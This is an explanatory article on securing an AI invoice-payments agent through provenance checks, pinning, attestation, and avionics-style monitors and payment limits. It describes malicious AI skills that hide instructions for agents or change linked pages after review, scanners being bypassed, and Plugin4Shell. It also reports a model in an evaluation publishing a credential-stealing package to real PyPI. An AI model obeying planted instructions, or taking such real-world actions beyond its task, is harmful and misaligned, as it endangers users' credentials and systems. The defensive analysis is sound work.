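| Microsoft's GitHub Copilot | MCP servers outside a registry that the company chooses | Name or identifier in the registry |

Approving servers by name alone is weak protection, because the person who sets up a server can often choose its name. An employee could install an unapproved program under an approved name such as "accounting". GitHub warned in 2025 that users could evade its registry rule by editing configuration files. A rule that fixes the entire launch command, including the version, is harder to evade. For a remote server, a fixed web address ensures that the agent contacts the right operator.

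These allow-lists specify which sources an agent may use. To control the content as well, the invoice company needs its harness to check the material that arrives from those sources.

### A load-time check

The harness could run this procedure for every component, including those that arrive during a task:

1. **Resolve the name.** Look it up in the company's own list to get an exact source and version. If it isn't listed, refuse.
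2. **Fetch.** Put the component in a holding area, without running it or showing it to the model.
3. **Hash.** Compute the hash of the files actually received.
4. **Verify.** Check the signatures, and confirm that each attestation names this same hash.
5. **Compare with policy.** Check that the policy permits this hash, signer and build service, that the release is old enough, and that no required evidence is missing.
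6. **Record.** Save the hash, the evidence, the version of the policy and the decision.
7. **Load or refuse.** If everything passed, load the files hashed in step 3, without downloading them again.

The holding area matters because a component can act before the model reads it. Claude Code, for example, can run commands embedded in a skill while preparing the skill's text. Step 7 forbids a second download because the website might send a different file.

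Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes similar rules for agents that work on software and hardware. In Koch's design, evidence must refer to the exact item and the exact policy in force, and the system checks both again just before it acts. Each source of evidence can also establish only certain properties:

trusted properties = properties claimed ∩ properties this source may establish

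A build service might sign a statement that it built an invoice skill from a certain revision and that the skill is safe for payments. Koch's design accepts only the first claim, because the service is authorised to make claims about the build but not about payments. A strict version rejects the entire statement if it includes any claim the service is not authorised to make. The design has passed tests of scenarios encoded in its own software, but Koch does not claim that it performs better in real use.

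The record in step 6 may need extra work. Xia and colleagues found that the documented logs of Claude Code and Codex identify a skill but not its revision. Copilot CLI keeps the loaded text, so staff could work out the revision later. The invoice company's harness should write the hash rather than rely on the tools' logs.

The procedure also works only if components cannot be installed any other way. An agent that can run shell commands might install a package straight from npm. The company would have to block such installs and make its internal repository the only source.

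### The payments agent at the check

The table shows what happens when the agent's five main parts reach the check.

| Part | What the harness can hash | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code packages | Every file | The lockfile, and build attestations for some packages | Load if everything matches |
| Document-reading model | Every file | The publisher's signature, or the hash from the company's own tests | Load if it matches |
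| Invoice skill | The whole folder | The accountant's signed approval | Load if it matches |
| Accounting server | The tool list only | The server's web certificate and the supplier's statements | The supplier's promise |
| Hosted model | Nothing | The provider's web certificate and the model name in its replies | The provider's promise |

The volunteer probably hasn't signed the invoice skill. The policy can accept the accountant's signature instead, because the accountant read these exact instructions and can answer questions about them.

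Step 3 is a problem for the accounting server because the harness never receives the server's program. A web certificate confirms that the harness has reached the supplier's domain, but it doesn't identify the software running there. The supplier could sign a statement that it is running build 812. If the statement were false, it would help the company prove a breach of contract, but the harness would have nothing to check the statement against.

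Ngo, of Microsoft, notes that an inventory of a closed model may contain only the vendor's name, the version and a file hash, and customers of a hosted model can't check even the hash. SLSA's draft Dependency Track excludes such cases, because under its definition a package identifier "with no verifiable hash is NOT a dependency".

A strict policy would therefore refuse both services, and the agent could not work. The company can instead write an exception that names the service, the tasks it may perform and an expiry date. If the company needs more than a promise, it could ask the accounting supplier for a copy of the server to run on its own machines, or switch to a model whose weights it can download. The server copy or the downloaded model would go through the full check.

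### Verifying software on somebody else's server

Remote attestation lets a customer check what software a distant server has started. A security chip in the server hashes each program as it loads and combines the result with a running value, called a measurement:

*m*<sub>new</sub> = H(*m*<sub>old</sub> ‖ H(program))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means one value follows the other. Changing any program, or the order in which the programs load, changes the final measurement. The customer's software sends the server a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the measurement. The random number prevents a dishonest operator from replaying an old signed measurement. The customer then encrypts its request so that only the machine it has checked can read it. SLSA's draft Build Environment track would use the same kind of hardware to check the machines that build software.

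The customer still has to know which measurements to accept. An operator can help by recording each release's measurement in a public log, like the one Sigstore keeps for signatures, and by letting outsiders examine the software.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Each server accepts only code from a signed list that nobody can extend while the server is running. This matters because a measurement taken at startup would miss anything loaded later. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the software images so that researchers can compare them with the log, and provides a virtual environment for running them.

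Users still have to place a lot of trust in Apple, which designs both the chips that measure the software and the devices that check the measurements. A flaw in its hardware could make altered software look genuine. The public log makes it much harder for Apple to secretly run a special version for one user, but researchers still have to find any faults in the versions Apple publishes.

If the accounting supplier offered something similar, the harness could check the server at the start of each session. The company could accept only releases it had tested, but the agent would then stop whenever the supplier installed an update. Or the company could accept any release in the public log, which would keep out secret updates but not faulty ones.

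The hosted model's provider would have to hash the weights, the request router and the safety classifiers together. The hash would not reveal the weights, so the provider could keep them private. The company could use the hash to confirm that today's payments go through the same model it tested last month, but not to check whether the model matches invoices correctly.

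## Limiting what a component can do, whatever its origin

Some engineers conclude from the gaps in remote attestation that checks of origin will always be incomplete, because an agent's parts change often and many of them run on other people's computers. They would rather build a small part that rarely changes and have it limit what the other parts can do. The company would then rely mainly on a short program that checks amounts and bank accounts, and worry less about each new version of a skill or model.

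The idea has a long history in aviation, where engineers use it alongside certification.

### Separate partitions on a shared computer

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot or the displays. A fault in one rarely spread to another, but a large aircraft could carry as many as 50 processors. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) examines the alternative of having several functions share a computer, which saves weight and power but gives faults new ways to spread. Controllers lost the Phobos I spacecraft when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

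Partitioning is meant to restore the old separation. By Rushby's standard, software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. A hardware unit separates programs in memory by checking the addresses each one uses, so that none can overwrite another's data. Separation in time stops a program stuck in a loop from using up processor time that another program needs.

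ARINC 653 is an aviation standard for the interface between a partitioned operating system and its applications. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) explains that the engineer who assembles the system writes tables that allocate memory and processor time. The operating system runs the partitions in a fixed, repeating order, and partitions exchange messages only over channels listed in the tables. The tables also set the response to each kind of fault, such as restarting one partition or resetting the whole system.

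Partitions allow a Level D maintenance program to run on the same computer as a Level A autopilot. Without them, every program on the computer would have to meet the software level of the most critical one, because a fault in any of them could affect it. Suppliers can also test their software with the other partitions empty and expect it to behave the same way when those partitions are full.

*How to Certify Your Code Once*, a white paper from the vendor DDC-I, describes a partitioned operating system with a Level A linker, which connects programs to shared libraries at startup without altering the program or library files. An engineer can replace a mathematics library and verify it separately, without rebuilding the programs that use it, but must still test them together.

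Partitioning has to be verified too. Rapita Systems points out that ARINC 653 defines what partitioning does but not how to assure it, which a separate guidance document, DO-297, addresses. Partitions also do not protect a program from bad data that arrives through an approved channel, such as a wrong reading from the altitude sensor to the autopilot.

### A simple monitor over a complex function

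Run-time assurance deals with software that engineers cannot verify by the usual methods. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes a design for using such software, which it calls a complex function, on unmanned aircraft. The function may use machine learning, or may simply have "no pedigree". Four verified components surround it:

- An input manager checks incoming data.
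- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both.
- A recovery function can provide a simpler, safe output.
- A switch passes control to the recovery function when the monitor orders it.

The monitor acts at a threshold inside the safe limits, to leave enough time for recovery. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, gives the example of a cargo drone that must stay away from populated areas. If the drone crosses a set boundary, the system ends the flight, whatever caused the error. The paper traces the design to 1998 work on control systems and to Sha's later phrase "using simplicity to control complexity".

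ASTM also describes a system, used on US Air Force F-16s, that prevents crashes into the ground. The pilot is the unverified complex function in this example. ASTM calls a pilot's licence "a form of pedigree", but it does not cover every way a person can fail, and a licensed pilot may still become disoriented or lose consciousness. In May 2016 the system levelled the wings of a diving jet and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

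The protection works only where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can handle it. ASTM expresses this as an intersection:

protected situations = situations a monitor covers ∩ situations a recovery function covers

Designers may use the system only within that intersection. ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to compensate for a badly designed complex function.

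One aim of the standard is to let manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval, because the safety argument depends on the components around it. This makes the approach very attractive for an agent whose model may change without notice.

### Certificates for systems assembled in the field

Partitions and monitors still depend on someone who knows the complete system. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) considers machines from different manufacturers that are connected only after delivery. No manufacturer can examine every combination in advance, so the paper proposes leaving part of the safety assessment until the machines are connected.

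One method is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, which Schneider and Trapp developed into a model that machines can evaluate while running. Each certificate lists the guarantees a component can give, the demands it makes of other components, and the evidence it must collect itself, and links them with simple AND and OR rules. *WAP* (2021) specifies that safety experts or authorised bodies check the arguments by hand and issue the certificates during development, so only the matching of guarantees to demands is automatic.

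Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* gives the example of a component that guarantees to keep a distance within 5 millimetres. The guarantee holds only if the installation is approved, the measured distance is at most 50 metres, and another system guarantees a signal delay of at most 5 milliseconds. When someone connects the two systems, software checks that the guarantee offered and the guarantee demanded concern the same service and have compatible ranges. During operation, monitors keep checking the evidence, and a guarantee lapses if its conditions no longer hold.

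The invoice company could use the same check for a payment tool. Suppose the accounting supplier guarantees that the tool handles only payments from €0 to €5,000, and the company requires a limit of €10,000 or lower. The guarantee meets that requirement, so the harness would connect the tool. If the company lowered the required limit to €2,000, the harness would refuse. As long as the guarantee remained true and met the company's requirement, the supplier could update its server without a new review by the company.

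The two companies would first have to agree on what their terms mean, since one might use "payment" for a draft and the other for a transfer. A certificate for the invoice skill would also be hard to write, because "matches invoices correctly" can't be expressed as a numerical range that software could compare automatically. The method suits tools with narrow, measurable functions better than it suits instructions or models.

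### Ordinary security limits for an agent

A company can use familiar security controls to apply much of this thinking to agents, and it should place those controls outside the agent's own process. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside that process the weakest arrangement, because a single fault or hurried edit can disable both the agent and its limits.

The invoice company could put a small payments gateway between the agent and its bank. Only the gateway would hold the bank credential, so a malicious script could not bypass the limits by contacting the bank directly. The company could then add several controls around the agent:

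- **Separate credentials.** The order-lookup tool gets a credential that can read orders but not draft payments. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, credentials expire within minutes, which limits the value of a stolen one.
- **Restricted network access.** The agent can reach the accounting server, the model provider and the gateway, and nothing else.
- **Isolated execution.** Scripts from the invoice skill run in a container with no network access or payment credentials.
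- **Spending limits.** The gateway enforces a cap on each payment, a daily total and a fixed list of payees.
- **Human approval.** Staff must approve anything the company cannot easily undo, such as sending an invoice to an outside address.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any action that no policy permits. It also records the type of action attempted, so that staff can decide whether to allow it in future. It keeps only one entry for each type, because an agent may retry a refused action far more often than a person would, and a looping agent could otherwise fill the log. The invoice company should also limit how many calls an agent can make, much as ARINC 653 limits each partition's processor time.

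Separating the parts of a model's context is harder, since the model reads everything together. The company could use one model call to read the invoice and return only the supplier number, invoice number, currency and amount. Ordinary code would check the format of each field before passing it to the part of the agent that drafts payments. Instructions hidden in the invoice's text could not reach that part, but a false amount could, much as a wrong altitude reading can reach an autopilot through the proper channel.

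Evidence for the combined approach is still limited. Oswal and Cadeddu have tried their system in a few private pilots and report no measured reduction in losses.

### What a payment cap and payee list prevent

Suppose the company lets its agent release payments of up to €5,000 each and €20,000 a day in total, only to bank accounts already on file. The company doesn't check the origin of any skill, package or model. If the gateway works, the most it can lose through payments is

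maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

If staff check the accounts every five working days, the most they could lose between checks is €100,000. Any money lost would go to existing suppliers, which makes it easier to recover. Without a daily limit, 200 payments of €5,000 would cost €1 million in a day, even though each was within the cap.

The table separates the harms these limits prevent from those that need another control.

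| What goes wrong | Do the cap and payee list stop it? | Further control |
|---|---|---|
| An altered skill directs money to a stranger's account | Yes | None needed for this payment |
| A malicious package requests a €900,000 transfer | Yes | None needed for this payment |
| The model reads €480 as €48,000 | Yes | None needed for this payment |
| The model reads €480 as €4,800 | No | Compare the amount with the purchase order |
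| The agent pays an invoice twice | No | Reject repeated invoice numbers |
| A supplier bills for goods it never delivered | No | Require a delivery record |
| A script sends invoices to a competitor | No | Restrict network access |
| A fraudster emails new bank details for a real supplier | Only if the agent cannot edit the list | Have staff phone the supplier on a known number |

In ASTM's terms, the harms marked "No" fall outside the protected situations until the company adds another monitor. For payments, the recovery function can simply hold the payment and pass the invoice to staff, since an invoice can usually wait a day. But nobody can reliably recall a leaked document, so the company has to block the message before it leaves.

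Network restrictions reduce leaks but do not eliminate them. The agent must send invoice details to the hosted model and the accounting server to do its job. If the operator of either one misuses the data, the traffic will look normal. The company's choice of operators therefore matters even with strict limits on payments.

Attackers can also misuse a tool that the company wrote itself. Suppose the invoice company builds its own AI tool to update supplier records, and attackers steal the password of an employee who runs it. They could tell the tool to replace a supplier's bank details with their own. The gateway would then pay them, because their account would be on file.

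An origin check would not prevent the tool's misuse, because it would correctly identify the tool as the company's own. Denying the tool permission to edit the payee list would stop this attack, but only if the attackers could not restore that permission. A company handling large sums should therefore require one person to approve changes to an agent and a different person, using different credentials, to approve changes to its limits.

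### A record of what an agent may do

A company has to know what such limits are before it can judge them, and ordinary inventories leave most of them out. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes supplementing these inventories with a machine-readable record of an agent's authority, which covers its autonomy, tool permissions, credentials, memory, approval rules, logs and connections to other agents.

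If the invoice company replaced one PDF package with another, this record might not change. It would change, even with the same packages, if the company gave the agent a tool for releasing payments or removed a requirement for staff approval. Dutta and Moharir call such changes authority drift. A comparison program can flag them for review before the new version goes into use.

The researchers wrote records for 13 open-source agents and tested whether these contained the information needed to recognise 52 risk scenarios. AgentRiskBOM covered all the applicable categories of risk, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary SBOM and 20.9% for an AI inventory. This is unsurprising because the researchers designed AgentRiskBOM around the kinds of risk in the test. The result shows that the fields exist, but it doesn't show that reviewers would make better decisions with them.

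In a second test, the researchers made 33 changes to the records, such as adding tools, expanding permissions and removing approval rules. The comparison program found and correctly classified all 33. But each change altered a declared field, so the program could detect it just by comparing two files. It would miss a remote tool that gained new powers while its description stayed the same. Neither test involved live attacks.

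AgentRiskBOM also assigns each agent a risk score. A second scoring formula ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same risk label only 46% of the time. The researchers recommend using the score to decide which agents to examine first, not to certify them. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, so a reviewer would have many agents to examine.

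The records depend on accurate declarations. The invoice company could make its declarations more reliable by generating them from the settings that the gateway and the credential service enforce. If an administrator raised the payment cap, the record would then change automatically.

### The limits need provenance too

Supporters of provenance point out that the limiting software is itself a dependency. If an attacker replaces the gateway, the cap and payee list may stop working. In aviation, Nagarajan and colleagues say the components around a complex function need the assurance level that the function itself would have required. Krodel and Romanski likewise call for a partition to meet the level set by the worst failure it must contain.

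The invoice company would therefore have to develop its gateway to the equivalent of Level C. Unlike the hosted model, the gateway can meet that standard, because it is ordinary code with exact requirements. The company should also pin the gateway and its packages, apply the load-time checks, and protect the payee list from unauthorised edits. It would still have to do provenance work, but on far less software.

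Putting every limit in one place creates another risk. Krodel and Romanski describe two aircraft systems that can substitute for each other in an emergency. If both run on the same computer and that computer fails, the crew loses both. Similarly, one fault in the gateway could disable the cap, the daily limit and the payee list together. The company could ask its bank to enforce a second daily limit independently.

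Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. While building their system, Oswal and Cadeddu found that a program meant to verify records had verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. The invoice company could check for this by attempting a forbidden payment from a test account every morning. If the gateway accepted it, staff would stop the agent.

Limits also give investigators little evidence of what caused a blocked action. Suppose the gateway blocks a payment to an unknown account. The attempt could have come from an altered skill, a compromised package, a reworded tool description or a mistake by a model of known origin. If the skill caused it, other companies that use the skill may have weaker limits and need a warning. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that, without provenance, records of identity and permitted actions are not enough to distinguish these causes.

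The problem is worse if a compromised agent stays within its permissions. It could overpay a genuine supplier, with each payment below the cap, and the gateway would record them all as approved. Investigators would need the run records to find every payment that the same fault affected.

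## Does the reviewed component stay the one that runs?

Suppose the accountant reads the invoice skill on Monday and the agent follows it on Friday. Every practice based on review, from aircraft certification to the load-time check, depends on the reviewed version being the one that is used. People who prefer strict limits doubt that a company can guarantee this for an agent, and several incidents in 2026 partly support that doubt.

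### The assumption behind every review

Let *E* be the set of items a reviewer examined in full, each identified by its hash. Let *L* be the set of items the agent later follows as instructions or runs as code. Review-based practices assume that

*L* ⊆ *E*

which means that everything in *L* is also in *E*. The agent may leave approved items unopened, such as the foreign-currency file, but it must not use anything that nobody examined.

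Four controls are meant to ensure that the reviewed component is the one that runs, or at least to show when it isn't. A pin by name accepts any files that arrive under an approved name, address or version number. A pin with verified contents also checks the files' hashes. An inventory records what the agent loaded. A ban on outside instructions stops the agent from fetching further guidance from the web while it works.

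A control can fail in principle, when the software follows the rule correctly and the agent still uses something unexamined. It can also fail in implementation, when the rule would have worked but the software didn't follow it, which is the only kind of failure that better programming can repair.

Even matching hashes are not enough if the reviewer saw only part of a file. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which follows up an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, describes one simple way this can happen. A website displays SKILL.md as formatted text and leaves out comments, but the agent reads them in the raw file. The accountant should therefore read the raw file too.

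### A harmless skill with a changeable link

In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a test of how far a skill could spread if its folder contained nothing harmful. The skill's stated purpose was to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR got it accepted into a GitHub skill marketplace with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and then advertised it on Instagram. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by the skills registry skills.sh, rated it safe.

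The skill directed the agent to online documentation for installing the Stitch software. The address belonged to AIR rather than Google, but at first it led to the genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to include an instruction for agents to run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of them all. No one has independently confirmed these claims, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. There is better evidence for the method. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the test through public GitHub records and found the skill file still available there in September. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed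 several of the same scanners.

A pin with verified contents would not have detected the change, because every file in the folder stayed the same. The agent followed a page that was in *L* but not in *E*. This is a failure of principle, because a harness could check every hash correctly and still allow it. A ban on outside instructions would have prevented it. An inventory would have helped staff find the skill after AIR published its report, but they could not have told which version of the page each agent followed unless the harness had also saved the pages.

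A careful reader might well have approved the skill. Hoppe points out that its instructions would be good practice for any new software kit: treat the online documentation as authoritative, install whatever is missing, and don't bother the user with the details. Only the address was wrong, which a reviewer could have noticed by looking up the domain's owner. That check can also go out of date, because a domain can change hands or content after the review.

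A skill can contain a link to a scam even when its author meant no harm. In *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found some domains used as placeholders in examples were sending visitors to scams. These domains also appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub.

What a package name refers to can also change after review. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions naming a Python package that did not exist. In its reasoning, the model treated the exercise as a simulation, and it published a credential-stealing package under that name on the real PyPI registry. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anyone who had checked the name a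 day earlier, when reviewing the instructions, would have found no such package.

A ban on outside instructions is hard to enforce because the harness can't reliably tell whether a web page contains instructions or only facts. But the harness can control which addresses the agent reaches and what comes back. Suppose the invoice skill tells the agent to look up exchange rates online. The harness could fetch the rate itself, check that it is a number within 5% of yesterday's, and give the model only that number. If the skill refers to a page about tax rules, the accountant could copy the page into the skill's folder, where the hash would cover it, and update the copy when the rules change.

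An agent that researches suppliers on the open web can't work this way, since reading unfamiliar pages is its job. The company would have to accept that *L* will contain unexamined text and restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

### Skills that turned harmful after installation

In August 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs described a campaign that did change the skills themselves. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills on the web company Vercel's skills.sh and gave the copies similar names. The copies were harmless until they had gained a solid number of downloads, when the attackers added instructions to collect credentials and send them away.

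One family of these skills was installed more than 1.7 million times. The number of people who installed them may be lower, and Zenity could not say how many users lost credentials.

A company that had reviewed an early copy and pinned its contents would have kept the harmless version. Pinning only the name would have let the harmful version through, because the name stayed the same. But a verified pin protects only the version somebody chose. If the accountant had first seen the skill after the change, avoiding harm would have depended on spotting the new instructions.

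Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users who had already installed them still had to delete their own copies. An inventory would help users find those copies. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages holding names in reserve, and a reviewer can do little with these except refuse them.

Attackers can also take over a skill that people already use, which AIR calls SkillJacking. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports, by the firm's own count, 925 skills hijacked through their repositories and 134,000 agents affected. Pinning a skill by address would not help, because the address stays the same when someone else takes control of it.

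A version number gives more protection for packages in a registry. In September 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two genuine packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents. One was a plugin for the agent OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) lists three affected versions of the plugin and one of the other package, and says the attackers reportedly obtained publishing credentials through MemTensor's release system. npm and PyPI do not let publishers overwrite existing versions, so the attackers added new ones. A company that had pinned an earlier, clean version by number would have kept it. The volunteer's website has no such rule, so "version 1.3" of the invoice skill could be a different folder tomorrow.

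Pinning a component does not help if the reviewed copy was already harmful. OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026), an AI-compiled digest of press reports, covers a campaign that AIR named TrojanPony. Attackers hid a password stealer in supposedly improved versions of popular skills, and AIR counted 487 affected repositories on November 26. Three days later, skills.sh still listed an infected copy with passing results from three scanners. The reviewed copy was identical to the running copy, so a verified pin would have preserved the malware.

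The malware came with a genuine, validly signed program that loaded a malicious library from the same folder. This matters for pins because a harness that checked only the program's signature would have missed the library, but comparing the whole folder with an approved original would have revealed an extra file.

### Pins that four coding agents did not verify

Many marketplaces tried to prevent such substitutions by pinning each plugin to the hash of a reviewed commit, an exact snapshot of its source code. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

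On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned snapshot of a plugin, but none checked that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version.

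Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could become harmful without the user doing anything. An attacker first had to control the plugin's repository, for example by stealing its maintainer's account.

AIR notified the four vendors in June. The table is based on AIR's account and the public records that Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared with that account on September 27.

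| Agent | Vendor's response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed on June 17 that version 2.1.179 fixed the flaw | The release notes do not mention it |
| OpenAI Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on August 12 | The changelog has an entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix | No changelog entry for such a check; the documentation described pinned installs as safe from this kind of change |
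| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on August 4 that it would not fix a product it was retiring | Google had moved consumer users to another program in June |

OpenAI's changelog entry is the best evidence from outside AIR, because it describes adding the exact check that AIR said was missing. AIR's claim that the flaw affected millions of agents has no comparable support, and AIR also said in the same report that its own products had protected its customers.

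As of September 18, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent could easily have postponed the one for Claude Code.

Plugin4Shell was an implementation failure. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the repair takes one line: after fetching the code, the agent checks it against the pin and stops if they differ. The marketplaces could not make this repair for their users because the agent fetches the code.

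An inventory would have revealed the switch only if it contained hashes of the files received. An inventory that copied the pin from the settings would have listed the approved version while the agent ran another. The invoice company's run record, which lists declared and observed components separately, would have shown the mismatch.

The company can also test the check instead of trusting a product's documentation. After each harness update, an engineer could change one character in a folder and try to load it under its approved pin. If the harness loads the folder, it isn't checking the contents against the pin.

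Attackers can interfere even after a correct installation. Trent reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family has edited the settings of coding agents so that its own code runs when a session starts. Uninstalling the infected package may not undo the edit, because the settings are stored elsewhere. The harness therefore needs to compare the settings files, skills and packages with the approved record at every start.

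### What surveys of skills can measure

The security company Snyk scanned nearly 4,000 skills, according to Truth in IT. Trent reports that 13.4% had at least one critical issue, such as malware, hidden instructions or exposed passwords, and that more than a third had some security flaw. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious, more than half of them the work of a single attacker.

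The first rate is about 85 times the second, largely because it includes critical issues in skills that aren't malicious, such as a password that an honest author left in a script. The accountant choosing a skill can reasonably treat the higher rate as a warning about quality. The lower rate is closer to the chance that a randomly chosen skill comes from an attacker, although popular skills may be safer or more dangerous than average.

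Both rates describe skills at the time of the scan. A survey done while Zenity's cloned skills were still harmless would have counted them as harmless, and AIR's skill would have passed at any time because its files never changed. To measure how often reviewed skills change, researchers would have to hash the same skills every week and save the pages those skills link to. They could then report the share of skills whose files or linked pages had changed since approval, and check how many of the changes were harmful.

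That method would also work for MCP servers that run locally. For remote servers, researchers could compare tool descriptions from week to week, and they could study the source code if the operator publishes it. They would still not know whether the operator runs the published version.

### Models that change under the same name

Even without an attacker, the hosted model that runs may not be the one that was reviewed, because its provider can change it after review. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version agreed with and flattered users too readily, and withdrew it within days. The model's name stayed the same. OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder was a much smaller change of the same kind, while Anthropic covertly limited AI research with Claude Fable 5.

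The invoice company can pin a hosted model by name, and it should choose a name that the provider promises to keep fixed, though that promise may cover only the weights. The company cannot verify the pin without the model's files. If the provider changed what runs under that name, an inventory would still list the same name, and banning outside instructions would make no difference.

That leaves nightly testing, which can detect a change but not prevent it. The company should count wrong decisions rather than compare text, because the model's wording varies even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the model normally mismatches 2% of invoices, and an update raises this to 5%. If the company tests a fresh sample of 200 old invoices with known answers every night, it can expect about four errors a night before the update and ten after it.

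If the company raises an alarm at nine or more errors, it will get a false alarm about one night in 50 and catch the decline about two nights in three. It has about an 89% chance of catching the decline by the second night. Staff would then need to recheck a day or two of payments.

Some changes wouldn't show up in the sample. If a provider's new safety check blocked requests about virology, the results on 200 ordinary invoices would stay the same. The company could add a few invoices of every unusual kind it handles, but that wouldn't catch a change that affects only kinds it hasn't thought of.

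### Which components a company can hold fixed

The table compares the controls across the main cases. It assumes that the company had reviewed and approved a harmless version first.

| Case | Pin by name | Pin with verified contents | Inventory | Ban on outside instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's skill with a changeable link | Missed | Missed; the files never changed | Helps find users afterwards | Prevented |
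| Zenity's cloned skills | Missed | Prevented | Detected, if it hashes the files at each session | Missed; the harm was in the skill |
| Malicious MemTensor releases | Prevented, if the pin gave a version number | Prevented | Helps find affected machines | Missed |
| Plugin4Shell | Missed | Prevented | Detected, if it hashes the files received | Missed |
| Hosted model updated under the same name | Missed | Impossible | Missed, unless the provider reports the change | Missed |

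The invoice company can already keep its code packages and document-reading model fixed because it has all the files. It can do the same with a local MCP server installed from a lockfile, provided it also prevents the server from downloading more code as it runs.

A company can keep a skill fixed if the skill's folder contains everything the agent needs. If the skill links to other pages for instructions, those instructions can change after the review. Pinning a plugin is safe if the agent verifies what it receives. If the agent doesn't, the company can copy the approved plugin into its own repository, so that no outsider controls what the agent fetches.

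The company can hold the wording of the accounting server's tool descriptions fixed. It could do the same for the code behind them, or for the hosted model, only if the operators offered remote attestation or the company switched to running its own copies.

Even then, one part of *L*, the invoice, could remain outside *E* because no reviewer can approve it before it arrives. A dishonest supplier may have written instructions into it, so the company still needs the payment cap and the payee list.

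## Does a known origin predict how a component behaves?

Suppose every file matches its approved hash, and the accounting supplier and the hosted model's provider both offer remote attestation, so the invoice company can rule out substitution. The company then knows exactly what it is running and who made it, but it still has to work out what the agent will do.

Knowing the origin of ordinary code can help an engineer predict how it behaves. If a function in the harness sets the payment cap, the engineer can find the requirement behind it, read the few lines that implement it, and test each line. A trained model also has an origin and can be tested, but it has no readable steps connecting its origin to the behavior seen in tests.

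### Why full coverage can miss a wrong weight

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that tracing requirements to individual weights and measuring structural coverage both fail for a trained model. Every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

A model with one weight is enough to show why that matters. Suppose it decides whether an invoice matches its order by calculating

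score = 5 + *w* × *d*

where *d* is the percentage by which the invoice exceeds the order and *w* is a weight learned in training. The model accepts the invoice if the score is above zero. If *w* is −2, it accepts overcharges of less than 2.5%. If bad training data made *w* equal to +2, it would accept any overcharge at all. A test with identical prices runs the whole calculation and gives a score of 5 in both cases, so the faulty model passes with full coverage.

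An engineer would notice the wrong sign here. Nobody can find such an error by reading a model's billions of weights, so testers have to look for it in the model's answers.

### Learning assurance

In a 2024 concept paper, the European regulator EASA proposed a different kind of evidence, called learning assurance. This is planned work to establish, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must perform as required, handle inputs it has not seen before, and remain reliable in difficult conditions.

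The applicant starts by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work. For a camera that helps an aircraft land, these might include brightness, blur and weather. The invoice company could likewise list the languages, currencies, scan resolutions and page layouts its document-reading model must handle. EASA also expects the system to detect inputs outside the domain. If the company had tested only printed invoices, the harness could send a handwritten one to staff.

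EASA's data requirements include being able to determine the data's origin, alongside accuracy, correct labels, protection against corruption, and how well the data represents the domain. A collection of invoices could have a perfect record of origin and still represent the domain poorly because it contains no credit notes.

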